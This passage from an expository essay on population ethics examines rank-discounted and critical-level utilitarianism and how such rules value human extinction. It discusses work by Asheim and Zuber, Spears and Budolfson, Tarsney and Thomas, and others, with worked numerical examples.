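Rank discounting approaches critical-level utilitarianism as β approaches 1. As β approaches 0, it gives absolute priority to the worst off, then to the next worst off, and so on. Copying everyone in a population has an effect similar to lowering β. If ten people replace each member of the original pairs, ten at 3 and ten at 7 are better than ten at 1 and ten at 10, by 31.9 to 26.3, which reverses the ranking of the pairs. With enough copies, any β below 1 leads to absolute priority for the worst off.

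### What the rule implies for extinction

Asheim and Zuber do not give the figures below, which are derived from the formula with β = 0.9, g as the identity and c = 0. In *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, Asheim and Zuber (2016) show that c must be zero if every population of lives worth living is to rank above every population whose members are all at or below the neutral level. Suppose ten people have lived so far, each at level 10.

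| What follows the ten people at 10 | Value of the whole history | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58.6 | 0 |
| An endless future at 20 | 121.4 | 62.8 |
| An endless future at 10 | 90.0 | 31.4 |
| Ten people at 5 | 49.7 | −8.9 |
| An endless future at 5 | 45.0 | −13.6 |
| One person at −1 | 51.9 | −6.8 |
| Ten people at 1, then an endless future at 20 | 48.2 | −10.4 |

At any given level of well-being, the loss from extinction has an upper limit, however many future people there would have been. Future people who are at least as well off as the first ten rank after them, and the remaining weights add up to only about 3.1. An endless future at 10 therefore adds at most 31.4, and one at 20 adds at most 62.8. Raising well-being further would raise the limit again.

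Newcomers who are worse off take the earlier ranks, which carry more weight. Ten people at 5 take ranks 1 to 10 and contribute 29.3, but they push the existing people into ranks 11 to 20. The existing people's contribution falls from 58.6 to 20.4, although their well-being is unchanged. As more people at 5 arrive, the existing people's weight approaches zero and the total approaches 45. Because this is less than 58.6, extinction ranks above an endless future of lives worth living, even though the critical level is zero.

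Adding people who all live at the same level makes the history better only if that level is above about 6.5, whether there is one of them or a trillion. The threshold rises with the number of people who have already lived. If a hundred people rather than ten had already lived at level 10, the threshold would be 9.9997, and a future in which everyone lived at 9.9 would be worse than no future.

Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that their rule violates the mere addition principle, but reply that adding people with poor lives increases inequality. They also prove in their 2016 paper that no social ordering can combine mere addition with egalitarian equivalence and a preference for more equal distributions. This result is in line with the earlier argument from mere addition to the repugnant conclusion. The appeal to inequality is less convincing than the proof, because it can hardly explain why a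 future at 9.9 after a past at 10 should be worse than extinction.

The last two rows of the table are even harder to accept. Under rank discounting, adding one person with a bad life, at −1, is better than adding ten people with good lives, at 5, so the view implies the ordinary sadistic conclusion, though not the very sadistic one. It also implies that ten people with poor but worthwhile lives are enough to make an endless future at 20 worse than extinction.

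Deaths matter much more here than under total utilitarianism. If the catastrophe cut two of the first ten lives from 10 to 5, the value of the history that ends in extinction would fall from 58.6 to 50.1. That drop is over a quarter as large as the loss of an endless future of lives at 10.

### At the scale of human history

Suppose β is one billionth below 1, so that the weights add up to about a billion. If everyone in the future is better off than all 100 billion past people, future people together get at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the total weight, however many of them there are. Under the rule, it would hardly matter whether such a future happened.

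The living would also have little weight, but far more than their successors. If the eight billion people now alive were better off than all the dead, and everyone born later were better off still, the living would together have about 3,000 times the weight of everyone who could come after them. On these assumptions extinction is bad almost entirely because of the deaths it involves, as it was with Dasgupta's weight compounding. (With β one trillionth below 1, the future would have about 90% of the total weight.)

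If future people are worse off than everyone in the past, they have a great deal of weight. With β one billionth below 1, adding a billion such people reduces everyone else's weight to 37% of what it was, and adding ten billion reduces it to less than 0.01%.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2022), the philosophers Tarsney and Thomas list rank discounting among the views that need not treat human survival as astronomically important. They prove that several such views, including average utilitarianism, come to match additive rules if enough unaffected people exist. But under rank discounting, adding more past people only reduces the weight of a better-off future.

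One response is to count only people who are alive now or will live later, which Asheim and Zuber (2018) favour in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*. In the small example, this can reverse the verdict. While the first ten people are alive, an endless future at 5 is worse than extinction. Once they have died and no longer count, every further person at 5 makes things better. Under this rule, the first ten should therefore have no successors, but any successors they did have should continue the population. Asheim and Zuber accept that the dead must count for the rule to be consistent over time. They also reject Dasgupta's generation-relative approach, because later generations' choices about having children affect how good it is to add people today.

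The 2018 paper shows that declining weights other than powers of β would also work. It considers rules that add up weighted well-being by rank, and asks which of them avoid the repugnant conclusion, the very sadistic conclusion and a third conclusion, that one person slightly better off than everyone in an excellent population is better than that whole population. A rule avoids all three exactly when its weights have a finite sum and the second-worst-off person gets some weight. Because the sum is finite, every such rule also limits the loss from extinction at any given level of well-being. In one of the paper's examples, the weights fall linearly to zero at some rank R. If more than R people have already lived, future people who are better off than all of them add no value.

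### When the future is uncertain

The 2016 paper extends the rule to outcomes in which nobody knows who will live. Each possible person has a level of well-being and a probability of existing, and takes up a length of the line equal to that probability. Someone who is certain to exist takes up one full rank, and someone with a 50% chance takes up half a rank. A person whose life may turn out well or badly counts as two possible people. The sum becomes an integral,

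V = ∫₀^ν e^(−δρ) [g(u(ρ)) − g(c)] dρ,

where ρ is the position in the line, u(ρ) is the well-being of the person at that position, ν is the expected number of people, and δ = −ln β is the rate at which the weight falls. If everyone is certain to exist, this gives the same ranking as the 2014 formula.

Asheim and Zuber then consider a constant population that survives each period with probability π, so that generation t exists with probability πᵗ. As δ approaches zero, the weight on that generation approaches πᵗ, as in Stern's approach. When δ is positive, generations are discounted both for the risk of extinction and by rank. The two kinds of discounting reinforce each other if later generations are better off, and may work against each other if they are worse off.

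The difference from Stern can be very large. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, Stern's hazard rate gives an expected future of about 125 billion people, and halving the rate doubles the value of that future. Under rank discounting with β one billionth below 1, if everyone has the same well-being, the value is already so close to its maximum that halving the hazard rate adds almost nothing.

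Asheim and Zuber reach what they call a "stark conclusion", that a higher probability of extinction may be better if well-being per person declines over time. In the small example, if ten further people at 5 have a 50% chance of existing, the history has a value of 53.0 on the table's scale. The value is 49.7 if they are certain to exist and 58.6 if they are certain not to. Asheim and Zuber suggest that including parents' feelings for their descendants might soften the result, since well-being would then depend partly on having successors and on how those successors fare.

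If everyone has the same well-being, only the expected number of people matters. Ten people for certain are then as good as an even chance of twenty or none, so the rule adds no penalty for risking extinction beyond the expected loss of people. It also ranks ten billion people alive for 100 years equally with one billion alive for 1,000 years if the total number who ever live is the same.

An economist applying the rule also cannot stop a model at the date when the economy settles down, as climate modellers often do. *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism* (Asheim and Zuber 2014), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, considers several family lines that settle permanently at different levels of well-being. As the expected number of later generations grows, everyone above the lowest of those levels loses almost all weight. Leaving out the distant future would therefore give better-off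 people more weight than the rule does.

Asheim and Zuber also concede that the rule can be inconsistent over time, because its ranking of options may depend on people who could have existed but never will. Suppose a coin toss decides between two worlds. If it lands heads, twenty people live at 5. If tails, only two people live, and a planner must choose between leaving them at 1 and 10 or at 3 and 7. Before the toss, with β at 0.9, the better plan is to choose 3 and 7 if the coin lands tails, because the twenty possible people rank below the better-off member of the pair, whose welfare therefore gets much less weight. After the coin lands tails, a planner who ignores the twenty will prefer 1 and 10.

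Asheim and Zuber see two ways to deal with this inconsistency. A planner could keep counting the people who might have existed, which makes choices consistent but requires information about everything that could have happened. Or the planner could accept that later decision-makers will depart from the original plan, and choose the best policy given what they will do. This is more practical, but the result may be worse than the best original plan.

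### Criticism and alternatives in 2025

In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, Sakamoto (2025) objects that rank discounting protects minorities too much and neglects the interests of the whole. At β = 0.9, the hundred worst-off people get more than 99.99% of the weight, however large the population is. At β = 0.99, a thousand people at welfare level 100 count as better than a million at 99. Sakamoto proposes that a small loss to one person should not outweigh large gains to a sufficiently large proportion of the population. He proves that an ordering can satisfy this condition and still protect a very badly off person from large losses that bring tiny benefits to many rich people. The two requirements conflict if the condition refers to a fixed number of people instead of a proportion.

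Another of his papers, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), drops rank weights and compares outcomes first by their bad lives and then, if those are equally bad, by their good ones. Adding one person with a sufficiently bad life therefore makes an outcome worse, however much happy people gain. We can infer that a long future containing one such life would rank below a painless extinction, even if everyone else in it lived very well.

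## Spears and Budolfson: whether avoiding repugnance can decide the matter

Positive critical levels and rank discounting both avoid the repugnant conclusion, which is partly why their supporters accept awkward results in other cases. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that this trade-off is not worthwhile, because every plausible social ordering has repugnant implications. If so, the wish to avoid them is no reason to prefer one rule, or one verdict on extinction, over another.

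### Adding people to a world that already has some

Parfit's example compares two populations with no members in common, and economists kept this feature in their formal definitions. Real choices are never like that, because people who have already died belong to every population we could choose between. Dasgupta dismissed the Genesis Problem on similar grounds. Spears and Budolfson see no moral reason to leave unaffected people out, so they widen the definition to include them. Under their unrestricted repugnant conclusion, for any number of excellent lives and any wellbeing level above zero, however low, there is some possible group of unaffected people such that adding enough lives at that level to the group would be better than adding the excellent lives.

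Average utilitarianism avoids the old version but not the new one. Suppose ten unaffected people live at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The average would be −0.5 with the first option and about −0.01 with the second, so average utilitarianism prefers the second, in which the extra people dilute the bad lives. Total utilitarianism prefers the first, because the ten people at 9 add 90 to the total and the 10,000 add only 0.01. It would prefer the low-level lives only if there were more than 90 million of them. If the low level were exactly zero, total utilitarianism would prefer the ten people at 9 however many neutral lives were on offer, but average utilitarianism would still choose the neutral lives.

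The unaffected people need not have bad lives. If 10,000 of them each have welfare 0.5, adding ten people with welfare 100 raises the average to about 0.6, while adding 10,000 people with welfare 1 raises it to 0.75.

### Theorem 1

The paper's main theorem generalises this example. Under its central axiom, Aggregation, a group of fixed size matters less and less as the rest of the population grows. More exactly, if enough people outside the group live at a given level, the whole population is better than one of the same size in which everyone lives slightly below that level, and worse than one in which everyone lives slightly above it.

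The theorem also requires one of two conditions on populations in which everyone is equally well off. Either a larger population at a higher positive level is always better than a smaller one at a lower positive level, or any population with good lives is better than any with bad lives. Every anonymous social ordering that satisfies Aggregation and one of these conditions implies the unrestricted very repugnant conclusion, in which any number of terrible lives can be added along with the barely good ones. In the first example, adding ten people at −10 along with the 10,000 would still leave the average at about −0.02, which is better than −0.5.

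The proof follows the same steps as the example with 10,000 people at 0.5. A large enough unaffected population makes the excellent lives almost irrelevant, so adding them is worse than having everyone slightly above 0.5. Adding enough people at 1 is better than having everyone slightly below 1, whatever terrible lives are added with them. The uniform population slightly below 1 is larger and better off than the one slightly above 0.5, so it is better, and the result follows by consistency.

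Theorem 1 covers total and average utilitarianism, their versions with a concave g, and number-dampened utilitarianism with a threshold of zero. Average utilitarians therefore can't claim that their view, unlike total utilitarianism, avoids repugnance.

They can reply that the definition requires only that some possible group of unaffected people produces the result, and that in both examples those people are worse off than the barely good lives. If the people who have lived so far average 5, adding people at 0.000001 lowers the average and adding people at 9 raises it, so average utilitarianism chooses the excellent lives. Every real choice involves unaffected people, which is a good reason to include them in the definition but doesn't show that any real choice has the repugnant result. Spears and Budolfson could answer that Parfit's original case is just as hypothetical, and that nobody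 thought this made it harmless.

### Why critical levels and rank discounting need a second result

Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies Aggregation, but if the critical level c is positive, it violates both conditions on equal populations. With c at 3, a million people at welfare level 2 have a total value of −1 million and ten people at level 1 have a total value of −20, so the smaller and worse-off population counts as better under this principle. Spears and Budolfson consider such a choice at least as repugnant as Parfit's, although the standard definitions do not count it as repugnant.

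Rank discounting satisfies both conditions if c is zero, but it violates Aggregation. If β is 0.9, a population with one person at 0 and everyone else at 10 is never better than an equally large population with everyone at about 9, however large the populations are, because the worst-off person keeps a tenth of the total weight. Tarsney and Thomas confirm that rank discounting does not imply the unrestricted repugnant conclusion. Theorem 1 therefore rules out neither of the main alternatives to total utilitarianism.

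Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to reach them. Their extended very repugnant conclusion counts tiny benefits to existing people as well as added lives that are barely worth living. The conclusion is that creating many terrible lives can be better than creating many excellent ones, if enough other people each receive one tiny benefit. Their Proposition 1 shows that a social ordering implies this if it is continuous and anonymous, favours improvements for people in populations of fixed size, and satisfies at least the upper half of Aggregation. Under that half, a large enough crowd at one level, together with any fixed group, is worse than the same number of people all slightly above that level. Critical-level utilitarianism and rank discounting both meet these requirements.

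Suppose a hundred people live at −10.01. One option adds a person at 100. The other adds a person at −10 and raises each of the hundred by 0.01. Under rank discounting, with β at 0.9 and c at zero, the first option has a value of −90.09 and the second −90.00. The option that creates the terrible life therefore ranks higher, because the person at 100 would take the last rank, where the weight is about 0.00002. Under total utilitarianism, the first option is much better, since it adds 100 to the total and the second subtracts 9. Under both total and critical-level utilitarianism, creating the terrible life would be better only if more than 11,000 people received the 0.01 benefit.

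### Whether this is still repugnance

Both options in that example contain the same number of people, so it doesn't involve trading the quality of lives against their number, which was what troubled Parfit. Someone could object to replacing excellent lives with a vast number of barely good ones, yet accept that enough small benefits to people who exist anyway can outweigh almost anything. They would have no reason to regard Proposition 1 as a form of the conclusion they wanted to avoid.

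Spears and Budolfson welcome part of this. They say that adding up tiny changes causes the same discomfort when the population is fixed, so the problem was never specific to population ethics. But this supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Proposition 1 shows that every plausible ordering gives strange results in some extreme case. Those results may not be equally bad, so a theorist could still prefer a rule whose worst results seem easier to accept.

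The argument from Theorem 1 is stronger, because it keeps the choice between adding excellent lives and adding barely good ones. It depends on the premise that if the original repugnant conclusion is enough to disqualify a rule, so is the version with unaffected people. Anyone who thinks unaffected people should never influence a ranking must accept this premise, because for them the two versions are equivalent. Average utilitarians and rank-discounters think unaffected people can influence a ranking, so they can more easily deny the premise. Tarsney and Thomas call the version with unaffected people Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as counterintuitive as the original.

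Lexical views, on which no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh an excellent life, escape both results. They violate even the upper half of Aggregation, since one excellent life would count for more than a slight improvement to any number of poor ones. Baker (2024) discusses such views and writes that many people still think a theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion or its negative counterpart, on which enough barely bad lives are worse than any number of hellish ones. A view with a range of critical levels escapes Theorem 1 because it leaves some populations unranked, but it does not escape the extended conclusion, because the critical level cancels out when both options contain the same number of people.

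Baker was responding to *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), a statement by 29 economists and philosophers, including Spears and Zuber. They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. Asheim and Zuber both signed, although their 2014 paper on rank discounting was titled *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. Parfit never stopped looking for a way to avoid the conclusion, but in his last paper on the subject, which Spears and Budolfson quote, he admits that it was a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible.

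### What remains of the case for each rule

On extinction, the argument weakens the case for high critical levels the most. Independence from unaffected people supports the critical-level formula but does not determine c, and the main reason for setting c well above zero was to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Without that reason, the claim that extinction is better than a trillion lives at 5 has to rest on a direct judgement that lives at 5 are not good enough to add, even though they are good for the people living them. Someone could hold that view, but few people would find it obvious.

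Rank discounting loses less support because Asheim and Zuber also defend it as a fair way to divide burdens between generations. Spears and Budolfson accept that it may be the best rule for that reason, and they leave open whether the critical level should be zero or positive. Their argument removes an objection to total utilitarianism but gives no positive case for that view, so it cannot establish that the loss from extinction grows in proportion to the number of future people.

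Spears and Budolfson suggest that the choice of rule may matter little in practice, because the rules recommend the same policies when β is close to 1 and c is close to zero. For extinction, however, the parameters have to be extremely close to those values, since even a β one billionth below 1 can give a better-off future almost no weight.

### Fitting the rules to human history

In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), Spears and Stefánsson offer a way to decide how close β must be. They keep the old definition of the repugnant conclusion, so their result does not depend on the 2021 redefinition. They test rank discounting and a version of number-dampened utilitarianism that multiplies average well-being by 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number of people who ever live. The second rule behaves like total utilitarianism when n is small compared with K and like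 average utilitarianism when n is large.

They assume a history with 120 billion past people at 1, a billion people at 2, and a trillion future people at 10. A life at 2 stands for an excellent life by present standards, such as that of a happy professor in a rich country. They then assume that adding one more person at 2, without affecting anyone else, would not make this history worse.

This modest assumption severely restricts the rules. Under rank discounting, the newcomer pushes a trillion better-off people down by one rank. The addition is acceptable only if the last of those trillion people gets at least 80% of the first person's weight, so β must be at least 0.999999999999777. For the other rule, K must be at least 2.35 trillion.

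With those values, both rules come close to total utilitarianism. Spears and Stefánsson ask how many people at one-hundredth of the well-being would be better than ten billion very well-off people. The answer is more than 1 trillion under total utilitarianism, 1.13 trillion under rank discounting, and 1.30 trillion under the number-dampened rule. Anyone who finds the first answer repugnant could hardly be content with the other two.

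They do not apply the figures to extinction, but the consequences follow from the formula. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, and that all future people are better off than they were and equal to each other. With the lowest permitted β, losing a trillion future people is about as bad as losing 0.88 trillion would be under total utilitarianism. Losing ten trillion is as bad as losing 3.9 trillion, and losing an endless future is as bad as losing 4.4 trillion, so the loss still has a limit.

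The limit also depends on the size of the assumed future. If the history contained a quadrillion people at 10 instead of a trillion, the same assumption about the professor would require a β closer to 1 and raise the limit about a thousandfold. If we assume that adding the professor is acceptable however many better-off people there will be, no β below 1 satisfies that assumption.

A rank-discounter can reject the assumption because adding the professor increases inequality in a world where nearly everyone else is five times better off. Spears and Stefánsson mention another option, putting an upper limit on g. If a life at 10 counts for hardly more than a life at 2, moving the better-off people down in rank reduces total value by less, and β can be lower. But large gains to people who are already well off then count for almost nothing.

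### Very large numbers of unaffected people

Tarsney and Thomas reach a similar result without assuming anything about a professor. If m unaffected people have an average well-being of c, adding n people at u changes the average by n(u − c)/(m + n). When m is much larger than n, this is close to n(u − c)/m, which is proportional to the value of the additions under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of c. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks choices as if the critical level were the average well-being of the unaffected.

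Spears and Budolfson prove the same for variable-value views, which multiply a function of average well-being by a function of population size that has an upper limit. Several egalitarian views, which subtract a penalty for inequality, approach a sum of transformed well-being instead.

The size of the unaffected population depends mostly on whether animals count. About 100 billion humans have lived, but Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. In their extinction example, ten billion people are alive with an average well-being of 1, and 10¹⁷ people with a well-being of 2 will follow if humanity survives. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the unaffected population has an average well-being of zero. Their figures imply that, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, the living should be willing to give up the following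 share of their well-being.

| Unaffected lives | Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% | 2% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% | 2% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% | 2% |

The middle row uses a population of past mammals, with less weight on animals with short lives and small brains. Even with this weighting, average utilitarianism values survival 2,000 times more than it would with no unaffected lives. But if the unaffected were better off than future people, average utilitarianism would favour extinction just as strongly.

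An average utilitarian might try to avoid all this by ignoring the past. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people at different times would then work against each other. Suppose Alice must create either one person at 0, who will die before Bob makes a choice, or one person at −1, who will live after Bob chooses. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob ignores them and creates the one at 6, so the average from Alice's standpoint is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob counts them and creates the three at 5, so the average is 3.5. Alice therefore creates the person at −1, although the person at 0 followed by three at 5 would have been better by both Alice's and Bob's standards.

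Whether rank discounting follows the pattern depends on how its weights fall. If they level off above zero, it approaches total utilitarianism, at least for people no worse off than the worst-off of the unaffected. Asheim and Zuber's weights shrink towards zero, and their rule instead approaches absolute priority for the worst off, with a critical level equal to the highest well-being among the unaffected. (The proof covers additions within the range of well-being that the unaffected already span.)

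The rank-discounted rule leads to what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. Suppose a hundred people live at 100 and β is 0.9. Adding one person at 99 lowers the value of the outcome by almost 0.9, and adding an endless line of people at 200 after that would restore less than 0.05. The rule therefore ranks extinction above a future of endless lives at 200 if that future also includes one person slightly worse off than the first hundred. Unlike the earlier case of ten people at 1, this one involves no poor lives.

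A β very close to 1 is also less reassuring than it seemed once animals are counted. If 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals all rank below every human, then even at Spears and Stefánsson's lowest value of β, a slight benefit to one of the worst-off mammals would outweigh the whole human future.

### An argument from dominance

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) gives a more direct argument for adding up well-being, with two main premises. The first is that one option is better than another if its outcome is better however chance turns out. The second is that an option is better if it improves the prospects of people who are certain to exist and leaves everyone else exactly as they were. With a few technical conditions, these premises imply that the best option has the highest expected sum of g(well-being) − g(c).

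The second premise conflicts with taking the expected value of the rank-discounted formula. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann exists, at level 1. If she exists, Bob gets 1 under one policy and 9 under another. If she does not, he gets 8.5 under the first and 1 under the second. The second policy gives Bob an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 8.5 or 1, and makes no difference to Ann, so it should be better. With β at 0.9, however, the first scores 4.68 and the second 4.55, because Bob's 9 comes when Ann is there to push him into second place. (The paper's own example has 7 where this one has 8.5, and produces the reversal only if β is below 0.75.)

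Asheim and Zuber's 2016 rule for uncertain futures gives the right answer here, because it ranks all possible people together, but it violates the first premise. In the earlier coin-toss case, it ranks the plan with 3 and 7 above the alternative, even though that plan is worse if the coin lands tails and equally good if it lands heads. A rank-discounter therefore has to give up one of the premises.

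Despite the paper's title, its theorem does not determine the critical level, c. Someone who accepts both premises must agree that, at any given level of well-being, the loss or gain from extinction grows in proportion to the expected number of future people. But they can still choose a c high enough to make extinction the better outcome.
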